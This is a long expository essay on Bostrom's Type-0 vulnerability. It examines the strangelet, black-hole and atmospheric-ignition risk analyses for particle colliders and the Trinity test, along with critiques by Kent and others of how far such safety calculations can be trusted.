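# "Surprising strangelets": Bostrom's Type-0 vulnerability and accidental civilizational catastrophe

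## What Bostrom means by a Type-0 vulnerability, and objections to the category

A Type-0 vulnerability is a technology with a hidden risk that makes an accidental catastrophe for civilization the default outcome of its discovery. The people who go ahead with the technology have examined it and judged it safe enough to use. The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), where he examines more broadly whether some inventions destroy the societies that make them. His clearest example is a particle-collider experiment that produces a strangelet, a hypothetical small lump of up, down and strange quarks. The strangelet converts the ordinary matter around it into more of the same until it has consumed the Earth.

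### The urn of inventions

Bostrom pictures human creativity as drawing balls from a giant urn. White balls are beneficial inventions, and grey ones are mixed blessings or moderately harmful. A black ball is a technology that "invariably or by default destroys the civilization that invents it". A drawn ball cannot be put back, because nobody can un-invent a technology. No one has drawn a black ball so far, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than careful policy. His nearest human examples are local populations whose own technological practices may have helped to bring them down. The people of Easter Island, by the geographer Jared Diamond's account, felled their forests and then suffered environmental collapse. Bostrom finds further examples in other species, if evolutionary adaptations count as inventions. Biologists have asked whether plants that switch to fertilizing themselves, or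 spiders that settle into inbred colonies, gain an advantage that later leads to their extinction.

The vulnerable world hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one black ball. If technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless civilization leaves what Bostrom calls the semi-anarchic default condition. By this he means roughly the present world order, in which states have limited means of stopping individuals and small groups before they act, and no reliable mechanism exists for solving global coordination problems. Motives also vary so widely that a few actors, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even if doing so badly harmed them.

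Bostrom defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's people, or a fall of over 50 per cent in world GDP lasting more than a decade. This threshold is high, though well short of extinction. The two world wars and the Spanish flu together killed less than half that share of humanity, and world GDP fell by an estimated 15 per cent or less in the Great Depression. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but holds that nobody could reasonably be confident that it is false.

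Type-0 covers accidents, whereas Bostrom's other three types involve people who choose a harmful act. In a Type-1 vulnerability, a technology makes mass destruction so easy that the apocalyptic residual will almost certainly devastate civilization. In a Type-2a vulnerability, powerful actors can devastate civilization and have incentives to act in ways that cause or risk that outcome. In a Type-2b vulnerability, a great many actors each have an incentive to do slight damage, and the damage adds up to devastation.

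### From "Castle Bravissimo" to "surprising strangelets"

Bostrom introduces the category with an example from nuclear history. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller worried that an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere, but calculations indicated that it would not. In 1954 American scientists miscalculated the yield of a hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo, which was more than twice what they had predicted. If a nuclear explosion could have ignited the atmosphere, and scientists had overlooked this as easily as they later overlooked the Castle Bravo error, the first bomb test in 1945 would have ended human history. Bostrom calls this counterfactual "Castle Bravissimo".

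He then argues that it is an imperfect illustration. If careful work had left a 1 per cent probability of ignition, and another ten years of study would have settled the question, the leaders of the Manhattan Project would presumably have wanted humanity to wait. But they would also have feared that Germany was building a bomb and that Hitler would not stop for a 1 per cent risk, so they might have gone ahead with the test. (A note in the paper adds, however, that according to Albert Speer, the German armaments minister, the physicist Werner Heisenberg discussed a runaway reaction with Hitler, and that the possibility may have reduced Hitler's interest in the bomb.) In this version nobody wants the catastrophe, but rivalry pushes the key actors to risk everyone's lives. Bostrom classes this as Type-2a, with a probabilistic harm, and sees the same structure in a possible race to build superintelligent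 machines.

So Bostrom adds the condition that the outcome in a Type-0 case must result from bad luck rather than coordination failure. One can test for this by asking whether the key actors would still proceed if there were no rivalry between them. In a Type-0 case they would, because they would wrongly believe that the benefits outweigh the drawbacks, and their error would be large enough to devastate civilization.

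"Surprising strangelets" passes this test better, though not perfectly, since no wartime enemy pressures the physicists to proceed. Bostrom concedes in a note that the people who allocate science funding may care more about intellectual curiosity, and less about low risk and near-term material benefit, than the public whose money they spend. Nations also compete for prestige through big physics. Accelerators may therefore receive more money than a well-coordinated public would give them. If even an example chosen for its cleanness involves some coordination failure, probably every real project does, and the condition works better as a matter of degree, based on how much the decision to proceed depends on rivalry.

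Another note describes Type-0 as the limiting case of Type-1, where the number of ill-intentioned actors needed for devastation falls to zero. "Normally responsible" people can cause it even after giving the technology "an ordinary amount of scrutiny". Treating the two types as continuous hides a practical difference, because the remedy for Type-1 is to watch for malicious people and intercept them, which would not prevent a catastrophe that requires no malicious people.

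### A low credence and a high chance

Bostrom uses a strangelet disaster to illustrate a technology whose *default outcome* is devastation. This seems contradictory, because he also says that, according to the published analyses, such a disaster has a completely negligible chance of occurring.

There are two different probabilities here. One is the reviewers' credence, their degree of belief in disaster given their evidence. The other is the real chance of disaster once people use the technology, given how the world works. Bostrom's own 1 per cent story depends on this distinction. The 1 per cent reflected what the physicists didn't know, since the ten years of extra study would have shown that the real chance of ignition was either zero or one.

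Write V for the proposition that the vulnerability exists, and D for devastation after people use the technology. Then

P(D) = P(V) × P(D | V) + P(not V) × P(D | not V).

The definition of Type-0 makes P(D | V) close to 1, so disaster is nearly certain if V is true. The reviewers' overall estimate, P(D), is still low because they think V is improbable. If they give V a one-in-a-million chance and consider the technology otherwise harmless, they will put the risk of disaster at about one in a million.

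Bostrom mentions two ways in which the collider might destroy the planet. An event of negligible chance could happen anyway, or the safety analysis could contain a hidden flaw, which he thinks is far more likely. Only the flawed analysis gives a Type-0 vulnerability on his definition, since an event with a real chance of one in a billion is not a default outcome. "Bad luck" must therefore mean that the experimenters happen to live in a world where running the collider would destroy the planet by default.

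The definition is not limited to physics. Bostrom uses "technology" broadly, to include machines, scientific ideas, institutional designs and even ideologies. He expects the risk of accidental devastation to be negligible for most inventions, but possibly significant for those that perturb nature in a novel way or create conditions without historical precedent. A new chemical could do that as well as a collider could. While discussing Type-2b, he imagines that chlorofluorocarbons, the industrial gases that damaged the ozone layer, had been useful on a far larger scale and had dramatic, delayed effects on the climate. As long as nobody knew about those effects, even perfectly coordinated governments would have approved the gases, so the vulnerability would be Type-0. Once scientists had published the danger, continued use would be a Type-2b collective-action problem. "Castle Bravissimo" is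 similarly an accident if nobody suspects ignition, but a gamble if somebody calculates a 1 per cent risk of it. The type of a vulnerability therefore depends partly on what people know, and it can change while the technology stays the same.

In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023), the physicist Michael Nielsen concludes that whether a "recipe for ruin" exists depends on contingent facts about the world as well as on the laws of physics. By this he means a simple and hugely destructive procedure that is close to ungovernable. His example is a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and widespread sands of magnesium, each grain sealed in a thin layer of inert oxide. The inhabitants have never seen a fire, because carbon dioxide suppresses ordinary ones. But magnesium burns hot enough to break carbon dioxide down and feed on the oxygen it releases, so a little oxygen and an intense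 spark could set the sands alight. The same experiment is a classroom demonstration on Earth, but there the fire would spread across the planet. Nielsen did only basic checks on the chemistry. His definition puts the example near Type-1, but it fits Type-0 at least as well, because the first chemist to make some oxygen and strike a spark could start the fire without malice or any idea of the consequences.

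Nielsen also gives a reason why such a catastrophe could be easy to trigger even though it has never happened by chance. His example is ice-nine, a fictional form of water that freezes all the water it touches. Even over billions of years, random natural processes produce only an infinitesimal fraction of the possible arrangements of water molecules, whereas someone who understands water can go straight to the dangerous ones. Nielsen has a deliberate adversary in mind, but a curious experimenter also directs a search and may reach an arrangement that has never occurred in nature.

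### Does an accident belong under the hypothesis?

Bostrom's definitions of Types 1, 2a and 2b all refer to the semi-anarchic default condition, but his definition of Type-0 does not. It could hardly do so, because the bad-luck condition means that the accident would strike well-coordinated actors too. Yet the vulnerable world hypothesis holds that devastation is extremely likely *unless* civilization leaves the semi-anarchic condition. If leaving it gives no protection against a Type-0 accident, the "unless" clause does not apply to Type-0, and discovering such a black ball would be a reason for pessimism but not for stronger government.

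Type-0 fits awkwardly with the rest of the paper. When Bostrom discusses his two main remedies, preventive policing and global governance, he works through the other three types and leaves Type-0 to an endnote. His conclusion traces the "root cause" of civilization's exposure to the lack of those two capacities, but a miscalculation does not result from lacking either one. He also writes that the two together would stabilize "most vulnerabilities" and so make it safe to continue technological development even if the hypothesis is true. His claim about most vulnerabilities is defensible, but "safe" is too strong if any of the remaining black balls are Type-0.

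A defender could reply that "devastation unless exit", read strictly, requires only that devastation follow if civilization stays as it is. A Type-0 black ball would then make the hypothesis true whatever happened after an exit. But a hypothesis made true in this way does not support the remedies Bostrom wants it to bear on.

A better reply starts from the phrase "an ordinary amount of scrutiny". Coordinated actors go ahead in a Type-0 case because the usual checks find no danger, but a coordinated world could go beyond the usual checks. It could hold everyone back for ten years while researchers went over the question again, which the leaders of the Manhattan Project could not do. In a semi-anarchic world, a laboratory that waits may leave the experiment to the next laboratory. Bostrom himself writes that greater caution by the pivotal actor could help against a Type-0 vulnerability, but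 only if incautious actors do not rush in with the same technology before the world has found some other way to stabilize itself. Risk assessment has a similar limit, since it lowers the risk only if it leads somebody to take a further measure.

What Bostrom and colleagues elsewhere call the unilateralist's curse strengthens this reply. When several actors with shared goals judge a risky step independently, the chance that at least one of them takes it rises with their number. Suppose twenty laboratories each have a 5 per cent chance of wrongly judging a dangerous experiment to be safe. The probability that at least one proceeds is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent. All the laboratories mean well and the disaster looks like a pure accident, but a rule requiring them to pool their judgments would very probably have prevented it.

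Governance can less easily prevent an accident when all twenty make the same mistake because they rely on the same theory. Enforced delay might still help if the theory improves in the meantime, though nobody could know in advance how long to wait. Type-0 therefore fits the hypothesis only in part. Leaving the semi-anarchic condition offers protection if more scrutiny or a longer wait would expose the flaw. Otherwise, the accident still belongs in a list of dangerous technologies, but it is an argument against invention itself rather than against any particular world order.

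Stronger government might also make accidents more likely. Bostrom allows in a note that world leaders empowered by surveillance could be more or less prone to foolish decisions that increase Type-0 vulnerabilities, and he does not guess which. The economist Robin Hanson raised a related worry in a blog post, *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2018), responding to an early version of the paper. Hanson quotes the atmospheric-ignition case but does not analyse accidents separately. He argues that anyone who looks for unappreciated benefits of governance should look equally hard for unappreciated harms, and that "bad cases make bad law", meaning that policy goes wrong when it fixes on extreme and improbable scenarios. The objection is stronger for Type-0 than for the other types, because the case for governance here rests on a very small credence in an enormous harm, and there is also a small credence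 that a foolish world government would make such harm more likely. Hanson doubts that anyone can weigh such scenarios against each other with much skill.

In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković points out that all three features of the semi-anarchic condition matter only after someone has drawn the black ball. He would rather intervene earlier, by mapping the space of possible technologies so that people can find the black balls and leave them in the urn. He discusses the other three types of vulnerability but not Type-0, where advance warning would be most useful because policing can't stop a mistake. Such a map could identify areas that deserve close scrutiny, much as Teller's question did in 1942. It would help less if the error were in the science that the mapmakers themselves use.

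David Manheim, in *The Fragile World Hypothesis* (2020), finds the typology incomplete for another reason. Bostrom looks for a single fatal ball, but Manheim suggests that white and grey balls can bring down civilization by accumulating. Each new technology depends on others. A modern farm may need satellites, specialized chips and remote servers, where an older one needed a family, a blacksmith and draft animals. If a system requires all its components, and component *i* fails independently with probability Fᵢ, the whole fails with probability 1 − ∏(1 − Fᵢ), which is far higher than the average for its parts. Manheim hypothesizes that this fragility grows until a shock large enough to cause complete collapse becomes almost certain.

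Such a collapse would resemble a Type-0 accident, since nobody wants it and, on Manheim's assumption, the weak points are hard to see beforehand. But the hidden risk does not come from any single technology. Economic incentives also favour efficiency over robustness, so better coordination might prevent some of the damage, as in Type-2b. Manheim treats this kind of collapse as a fifth possibility, which seems right. He adds that proving no single invention destroys its inventors would not refute the vulnerable world hypothesis.

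Nielsen's more recent work focuses more on deliberate use. *ASI existential risk* (2025) argues that the fundamental danger of artificial superintelligence lies in the raw power it would confer and in lower barriers to dangerous technologies, which are mostly Type-1 concerns. His 2026 talk *Which Future?* does, however, open with the Castle Bravo miscalculation. His most relevant remark on accidents is in his 2023 notes, where he observes that the vulnerable world hypothesis is not empirically testable in the usual sense because it concerns all possible future technologies, though people can find it more or less plausible as their knowledge grows. A suspected Type-0 technology can be tested directly by switching it on, but the test could cause the catastrophe.

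## The collider safety reviews: theory and evidence from cosmic rays

Bostrom's strangelet example goes back to a public alarm in 1999. Brookhaven National Laboratory on Long Island was about to open the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which would collide gold nuclei at nearly the speed of light. In the July issue of *Scientific American*, the physicist Frank Wilczek compared strangelets to ice-nine. Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, suspected that this comparison had set off the alarm. On 18 July, a *Sunday Times* headline warned that a "Big Bang machine could destroy Earth". John Marburger, Brookhaven's director, asked four physicists to review the danger: Wit Busza and Robert Jaffe of MIT, Jack Sandweiss of Yale, and Wilczek.

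That October, *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* (Busza, Jaffe and colleagues, 1999) found no reason to delay the machine. After criticism of their reasoning, Jaffe, Busza and colleagues published a revised version under the same title in 2000. Both versions cover black holes and a collapse of the vacuum, but give most space to strangelets.

### How a strangelet could grow

Ordinary nuclei consist of up and down quarks. Identical quarks cannot share a state, so packing many of them together forces some into high-energy states. Converting some into strange quarks opens up new low-energy states, but the strange quark's greater mass adds energy. In 1984 the physicist Edward Witten suggested that the net effect might be to lower the energy, which would make strange matter more stable than ordinary nuclei. Ordinary nuclei could still exist if this were true, because a nucleus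 would have to convert many quarks at once to become a strangelet, since converting only one or a few raises its energy.

Suppose a collision produces a negatively charged strangelet that comes to rest in the surrounding material. It attracts a positively charged nucleus and absorbs some or all of it, releasing energy. The enlarged strangelet has a positive charge, which would normally repel other nuclei. But if the lowest-energy form of strange matter is negatively charged, the strangelet takes up electrons until its charge is negative again, and then it can capture another nucleus. The more quarks it contains, the faster it takes up electrons, so it grows exponentially.

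Dar and colleagues calculated that a growing strangelet would sink to the centre of the Earth once it weighed about 0.3 billionths of a gram. Above 1.5 billionths of a gram, it would be larger than an atom, and gravity and heat might keep it growing whatever its charge. It could end as a ball about 100 metres in radius with roughly the mass of the Earth. Jaffe and colleagues describe some ways the growth might stop early. For example, the strangelet might become stable with a positive charge, or the energy it released might break it apart. They do not know enough about the strong force, which binds quarks, to rely on any of these.

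### The theoretical case for safety

According to Jaffe and colleagues, RHIC could be dangerous only if four conditions all held:

- Strange matter is stable in bulk without outside pressure.
- Lumps small enough for a collider to produce last long enough to come to rest in matter, which takes about a ten-millionth of a second.
- Collisions between heavy nuclei can produce such lumps.
- The most stable form of strange matter has a negative charge.

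The reviewers think each of these unlikely. Searches have found no stable strange matter. Surface effects should make small lumps unstable, as they do light nuclei. Because strange quarks are heavier than up and down quarks, strange matter should contain fewer of them and so have a positive charge. A positive strangelet would attract electrons and sit in the surrounding material like an exotic atom. The reviewers compare making a strangelet in a heavy-ion collision to producing an ice cube in a furnace, because the collision is far too hot for something so loosely bound.

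Theory cannot settle whether strange matter is stable, which the reviewers call "unlikely, but not impossible". They are more confident that RHIC could not produce a dangerous strangelet, and here they offer a number. At lower energies, each further nucleon (a proton or neutron) that joins a clump of particles cuts the yield to about 0.02 of what it was, and each unit of strangeness cuts it to about 0.2. A dangerous strangelet might have the mass of 20 nucleons and a charge of −1, which requires 22 strange quarks. Starting from the two-nucleon nucleus that a typical collision produces, the yield per collision is roughly

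0.02¹⁸ × 0.2²² ≈ 10⁻⁴⁶.

RHIC's planners expected about 2 × 10¹¹ gold collisions in ten years, so the chance of producing even one such strangelet was about 2 × 10⁻³⁵. Even with weaker penalties of 0.1 and 0.5, the chance is only about 5 × 10⁻¹⁴. The estimate depends more on the assumption that strangelets form by clumping. Some theorists had proposed that they could instead form by "distillation", in which a hot plasma of quarks cools slowly by shedding strange antiquarks and leaves the strange quarks behind. The reviewers thought this very unlikely, because the evidence suggested that the plasma blows apart too quickly.

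### The Moon as a natural experiment

The cosmic-ray argument was meant to add evidence to the theoretical case for safety. Cosmic rays include fast iron nuclei, and the Moon has iron in its soil and no atmosphere to shield it. Jaffe and colleagues calculate that iron nuclei with energies above 10 GeV per nucleon strike iron on the lunar surface about 6 × 10¹⁰ times a second. (One GeV is roughly the energy equivalent of a proton's mass.) Over five billion years, that amounts to about 10²⁸ collisions, or 5 × 10¹⁶ for every collision planned at RHIC, and none of them has turned the Moon into strange matter.

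However, most of these collisions are a poor match for RHIC's. A nucleus needs about 20,000 GeV per nucleon to hit a stationary target as hard as two RHIC beams hit each other, and cosmic rays of that energy are much rarer. Nuclei as heavy as gold are also about 100,000 times rarer than iron.

Cosmic-ray collisions also differ from RHIC's in how their products move. RHIC's beams meet head-on with equal momentum, so a strangelet could emerge almost at rest. A cosmic ray hits a stationary target, so the products tend to keep moving into the lunar soil, where a fast strangelet would probably break up. For the 20-nucleon strangelet, the reviewers estimated the chance of stopping intact as exp[−350(γ − 1)], where γ is the Lorentz factor, which equals 1 at rest and rises with speed. That is about 17 per cent at a tenth of the speed of light, but only about 5 in 100 million at three-tenths.

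The reviewers reduced the lunar counts by a factor of a million to allow for the break-up of strangelets. The limit on the risk then depends on which lunar collisions count as equivalent to RHIC's.

| Collisions on the Moon | Number in 5 billion years | Upper limit on the risk over RHIC's planned ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Iron on iron, 10 GeV per nucleon | 10²⁸ | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| Gold-like nuclei on iron, 10 GeV per nucleon | 10²³ | 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
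| Iron on iron, RHIC energy | 2 × 10²² | 10⁻⁵ |
| Gold-like nuclei on iron, RHIC energy | 2 × 10¹⁷ | 1 (no limit) |

The reviewers preferred the strictest limit, since theory suggests that lower energies favour strangelet production and that iron is a reasonable substitute for gold. But the row that most closely matches RHIC gives no limit. No row gives a limit if strangelets always emerge at rest relative to the centre of the collision, because then no strangelets would survive on the Moon.

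### The supernova limit

To examine that last possibility, Dar and colleagues looked for a natural version of colliding beams. Two cosmic rays of nearly equal energy occasionally collide head-on in space. A strangelet from such a collision could be slow enough to survive, and would drift with the interstellar gas until the gas formed a star. It would then convert the star into strange matter, in an explosion resembling a supernova.

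Let p be the chance that one gold collision at RHIC produces a slow strangelet. Counting only collisions between very heavy nuclei at RHIC's energy or above, they estimated that ten billion years of cosmic rays would have left 10⁻⁴¹ p strangelets in each cubic centimetre of space. A star like the Sun forms from about 10⁵⁷ cubic centimetres of gas, so it would contain about 10¹⁶ p strangelets. Averaged over ten billion years, a galaxy of 2.5 × 10¹⁰ stars would then have about 2.5 × 10¹⁶ p stellar explosions a year. A typical galaxy has fewer than five supernovae in a thousand years, and they assumed that strangelets could cause at most half of these. Therefore p is below about 10⁻¹⁹, and the risk over RHIC's planned lifetime is below 2 × 10⁻⁸.

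### Kent's objections and the reviewers' reply

In *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, the Cambridge physicist Adrian Kent (2000) played devil's advocate against both limits. He pointed out that, even without any unusual assumption about speed, the Moon's survival gives no useful limit if only collisions of gold with gold produce dangerous strangelets in significant numbers.

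The supernova limit fails if strangelets are short-lived. A strangelet that lasted between about a millionth of a second and a million years could start a runaway reaction at RHIC, but in space it would almost always decay before it reached a star. A strangelet might also react harmlessly with hydrogen, the main component of interstellar gas, but grow among the heavier nuclei on Earth. Kent argued that a limit of one in 50 million is reassuring only if the chance that its assumptions are wrong is no higher than that, and neither group had shown this.

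In a 2015 note to *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2003), Kent observes that the lunar limits correspond to an expected total of one dangerous strangelet over the Moon's lifetime. At that rate, the Moon would still have had a 37 per cent chance (e⁻¹) of surviving. Excluding a rate with 95 per cent confidence requires an expected total of about three, which makes every limit in the table three times weaker.

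A dangerous strangelet would have to escape both limits. A short life would help only with the supernova limit, because a strangelet that came to rest on the Moon would have as much time to react there as at Brookhaven. It would therefore have to be short-lived and also either come only from the heaviest nuclei or always emerge slowly. That combination looks contrived, but the astronomical evidence does not exclude it.

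Jaffe and colleagues accepted that, under worst-case assumptions, observation alone sets no fully satisfactory limit. They replied that escaping the limits does not make a strangelet any easier to produce, and that basic physics rules out the danger even without cosmic-ray evidence. This reply holds if the theory is right, but the cosmic-ray argument was meant to check the theory independently. It cannot fully do so when its limits depend on theoretical assumptions about how strangelets form.

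In their reply, Busza and colleagues also withdrew some of their earlier assurances. In 1999 they had written that cosmic rays gave "ample reassurance", and that two of the weaker lunar limits still left "a comfortable margin of error". Kent calculates that one of those limits allowed a risk of about one in 10,000. The 1999 summary also put the lunar collisions at 2 × 10¹³ a second, over 300 times the rate implied by its own total of 10²⁸. In the revision, Busza and colleagues corrected the rate, removed the reassuring phrases, declined to decide what level of risk was acceptable, and no longer treated the cosmic-ray evidence as central. Kent understands that the US government had authorised the experiments based partly on the first version.

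### The observation selection effect

An observation selection effect also weakens arguments from the Earth's own survival. Observers can exist only where no disaster has yet destroyed them, so they will find that their planet has survived however common such disasters are. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, imagine that catastrophes typically sterilize a cosmic neighbourhood every 10,000 years and that the Earth has been lucky. The Earth's long history does not seem to rule this out.

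Looking at other planets is an easy way around the problem for strangelets. No other planet in the solar system has turned into strange matter in 4.6 billion years, and people would be here to notice if one had, unless the disaster had spread to Earth. Vacuum decay, in which empty space collapses into a lower-energy state, is harder to test. The collapse would spread at the speed of light, so nobody could see it destroy another place before it reached them.

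Tegmark and Bostrom therefore used the date of the Earth's formation. If catastrophes strike a region at random, on average once every τ years, the chance that it is still intact after t years is e^(−t/τ). When τ is short, few late-forming planets ever have observers, so almost all observers live on planets that formed early. If τ were a billion years, for example, a region would be about 60 times less likely to be intact 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang than at 5 billion years. The Earth formed at about 9.1 billion years, which would be surprisingly late if catastrophes were frequent. The calculation does not depend on how long observers take to evolve after their planet forms.

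Combining this with an estimate of when habitable planets formed, they concluded with 95 per cent confidence that τ is more than 2.5 billion years, and with 99.9 per cent confidence that it is more than 1.1 billion. They rounded the 99.9 per cent result to at most one catastrophe per billion years. From the RHIC review they took the claim that natural events would trigger such disasters at least 1,000 times as often as accelerators. Dividing 10⁻⁹ by 1,000 gives an upper limit of 10⁻¹² a year on the risk from accelerators.

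The calculation treats the Earth as a typical inhabited planet and the catastrophe rate as roughly constant. It also keeps the main premise of the cosmic-ray argument, that natural collisions are equivalent to those in the accelerator and far more common. That premise is safe for vacuum decay. Jaffe and colleagues estimate that about 10⁴⁷ iron collisions at RHIC's energy have occurred where their effects could have reached the Earth, and their figures imply about 10³⁷ even for gold. Kent disputes the premise for strangelets, however, and the limit of 10⁻¹² does not cover a short-lived strangelet that only gold collisions can produce.

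### What RHIC's own record adds

RHIC began colliding nuclei in 2000 and shut down in February 2026. By Tegmark and Bostrom's reasoning, a quarter of a century without disaster is weak evidence of safety. If a disaster would have killed everyone, anyone alive to check would see the same clean record whether the risk had been 1 per cent or 50 per cent. The record does rule out a machine that was certain to destroy the Earth quickly, but not a slow conversion that has already begun. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) describes the feared process as one that could take many years to become apparent.

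RHIC's measurements are better evidence. Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008) used them in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* to assess CERN's Large Hadron Collider (LHC). The mix of particles from RHIC's gold collisions closely matched a simple model of matter at about 1.6 trillion degrees, hot enough to melt almost any strangelet. The plasma flew apart within 10⁻²³ seconds, which left no time for distillation. RHIC had also collided copper nuclei, which are close to iron in size, and the same model fitted those results. This weakens Kent's suggestion that gold might behave very differently from iron, though RHIC measured known particles, not strangelets. The data also showed that the density of nucleons in the hot matter falls as the energy rises, so Ellis and colleagues expected the LHC to be even less likely than RHIC to produce strangelets.

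### Black holes at the LHC

The RHIC reviewers had dismissed black holes because gravity between colliding particles is far too weak to create them. But some theories with extra spatial dimensions allow gravity to become strong at the LHC's energies. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) traces how the safety case changed in response. In 2003 a CERN group argued that any black holes would evaporate rapidly. By 2008 physicists were also working out what would happen if the black holes did not evaporate.

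*Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes* (Giddings and Mangano, 2008) presents a series of arguments, each of which assumes that the previous one fails. The first is that the black holes would evaporate. Stephen Hawking predicted that black holes radiate away their energy, and one produced at the LHC should last only about 10⁻²⁷ seconds. No experiment has detected this radiation directly, but quantum mechanics gives a more general reason to expect rapid decay. If particles can combine to form an object, it can decay back into similar particles unless a conservation law prevents it, and no such law would prevent these black holes from decaying.

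If black holes produced at the LHC were stable after all, most would carry an electric charge, because the quarks that form them do. Cosmic rays would produce the same objects, and Ellis and colleagues estimate that cosmic-ray collisions with the Earth have already matched those of 100,000 LHC programmes. Charged objects lose energy in matter in a well-understood way. The Earth would stop charged black holes up to about half the greatest mass the LHC could produce, and the Sun would stop heavier ones. Both have survived billions of years of exposure to cosmic rays.

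This evidence no longer applies if the black holes lose their charge. A neutral black hole made by a cosmic ray would pass straight through the Earth and the Sun, whereas a slow one made by the LHC might stay trapped in the Earth. The process that removes charge relies on much the same physics as evaporation, so a black hole that became neutral without evaporating would be very odd. Giddings and Mangano consider the possibility anyway, so they look at white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop even neutral black holes. A white dwarf has about the mass of the Sun but is only the size of the Earth, and a neutron star is far denser.

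How fast a trapped black hole grows depends on the distance at which gravity changes from its stronger, extra-dimensional form to the familiar one. If this distance is less than about 200 ångströms (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre), a black hole could not grow significantly inside the Earth within the natural lifetime of the solar system, even at the fastest growth rate considered. If it is more than about 15 ångströms, black holes would have destroyed white dwarfs well before they reached their known ages, even at the slowest rate considered. These ranges overlap, so at least one of the two arguments applies at any distance.

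Strong magnetic fields can keep energetic cosmic rays from reaching a star, so Giddings and Mangano chose heavy white dwarfs with weak fields. They list eight, one of them about 2.5 billion years old. Neutron stars have stronger fields, but a neutral black hole created in a companion star could cross the field and enter the neutron star. Giddings and Mangano consider the neutron-star check good but less certain, because it depends more on which nuclei make up the most energetic cosmic rays.

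The case against dangerous black holes is stronger than the cosmic-ray case against strangelets, because it accounts for the difference in speed between natural and artificial products and does not rely on black holes evaporating. It also avoids the observation selection effect, since the destruction of a distant white dwarf would have harmed nobody on Earth. But it depends on calculations about cosmic rays and dense stars that apply only to a particular range of energies. When Sokolov and Pshirkov (2016), in *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production*, considered a proposed collider with about seven times the LHC's design energy, they had to recalculate how many black holes it would produce and how many the Earth would trap. They ruled out stable charged black holes at that collider, using astrophysical sources of black holes that earlier studies had not considered.

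## How far to trust a safety calculation: the record of past errors

Every safety case for a collider depends on a series of steps in theory and arithmetic, any of which might be wrong. Physicists faced this problem half a century before RHIC, when they had to decide whether an atomic bomb could ignite the atmosphere.

### Igniting the atmosphere

In 1942 a small group of physicists met at Berkeley to discuss bomb design. Edward Teller asked whether the heat of an explosion could make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. Each fusion would release energy, which might heat the neighbouring air enough to fuse more nitrogen, and so on around the planet. Robert Oppenheimer, who soon became head of the Los Alamos laboratory, took the question to his superior, Arthur Compton, while Hans Bethe, later the laboratory's chief theorist, checked the physics. In a 1991 interview, printed in the journalist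 John Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, Bethe recalled finding the reaction "just incredibly unlikely".

The fullest early calculation is LA-602, a Los Alamos report by Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller from August 1946, thirteen months after the first bomb test, Trinity. *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) explains the method, which compares the rates at which very hot air gains and loses energy. The air gains energy from nitrogen fusion and loses it when fast electrons swerve past nuclei and give off X-rays, which escape through the surrounding air. The reaction can spread only if the gain exceeds the loss. The report calls the ratio of loss to gain the "safety factor".

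Nobody had yet measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the three physicists deliberately exaggerated the danger. They assumed that nuclei fused whenever they hit each other hard enough to overcome their electrical repulsion, and that every fusion released as much energy as the worst plausible reaction. Even with these assumptions, the safety factor never fell below 1.6, according to *Nuclear physics of Alex Zhao's comment*, a 2026 essay that works through the report.

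The margin of 1.6 applies only at billions of degrees. At lower temperatures the loss is thousands of times greater than the gain. To ignite the air, a bomb would have had to heat a ball of it 57 metres in radius to billions of degrees, which would have taken about 100 million times the energy of the Trinity bomb. Bethe (1946) estimated that the air around a bomb reaches only about a million degrees.

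Konopinski, Marvin and Teller calculated in LA-602 that the atmosphere was safe, but they ended the report with a caveat. They wrote that there remained a "distant probability" that "some other less simple mode of burning" could sustain itself, and that further work was highly desirable because the argument was complex and experimental data were lacking.

Accounts differ on how sure the physicists were before the test. The 2026 essay calls it "entirely false" that they went ahead without knowing whether everyone would die, and Bethe told Horgan that he had been completely certain. Wiescher and Langanke are more guarded, because nobody could call ignition impossible without measurements of nitrogen fusion. Teller was somewhere in between in October 1945, when he wrote to Enrico Fermi that the risks had been greater at the first test than they would be with a hydrogen bomb, because the earlier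 conclusions had depended on longer extrapolations from known facts. The physicists seem to have had a strong argument, but one of its inputs was untested.

Later work tested LA-602's calculation. In the early 1950s Oak Ridge National Laboratory built an accelerator to measure nitrogen fusion, and found that nitrogen fuses less readily than LA-602 had assumed. In 1975, after a magazine article revived the fear, the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory ran the problem on modern computers. *LLL Comments on the Ultimate Catastrophe* (Batzel, 1975) reports that the team simulated a 375-megaton explosion, assuming that nitrogen fuses far more readily than the measurements allowed. The reactions died out after adding less than 2.5 per cent to the bomb's energy. Batzel, the laboratory's director, concluded that ignition was "completely impossible". In 1979, *Necessary conditions for the initiation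 and propagation of nuclear-detonation waves* extended the result to any explosion in the Earth's air or oceans.

In 1946, Bethe had also offered a natural precedent. The elements common in air and water are also common in stars, and the centres of ordinary stars are about twenty times hotter than the air around a bomb. If those elements could react quickly at such temperatures, the stars would have used them up. Bethe treated this only as supporting evidence, because astronomers' figures for the temperatures inside stars came from theory. Half a century later, Kent made the same kind of objection to the cosmic-ray limits, which also relied on theory.

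### Did Compton accept odds of three in a million?

In a popular version of the story, Compton approved the bomb test because the chance of destroying the world was just under three in a million. This version comes from an article the novelist Pearl Buck published in *The American Weekly* in 1959, after interviewing Compton. Accounts differ on the number. Kent and Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* give three in a million as the limit Compton set, while Horgan gives one in three million, which is nine times smaller.

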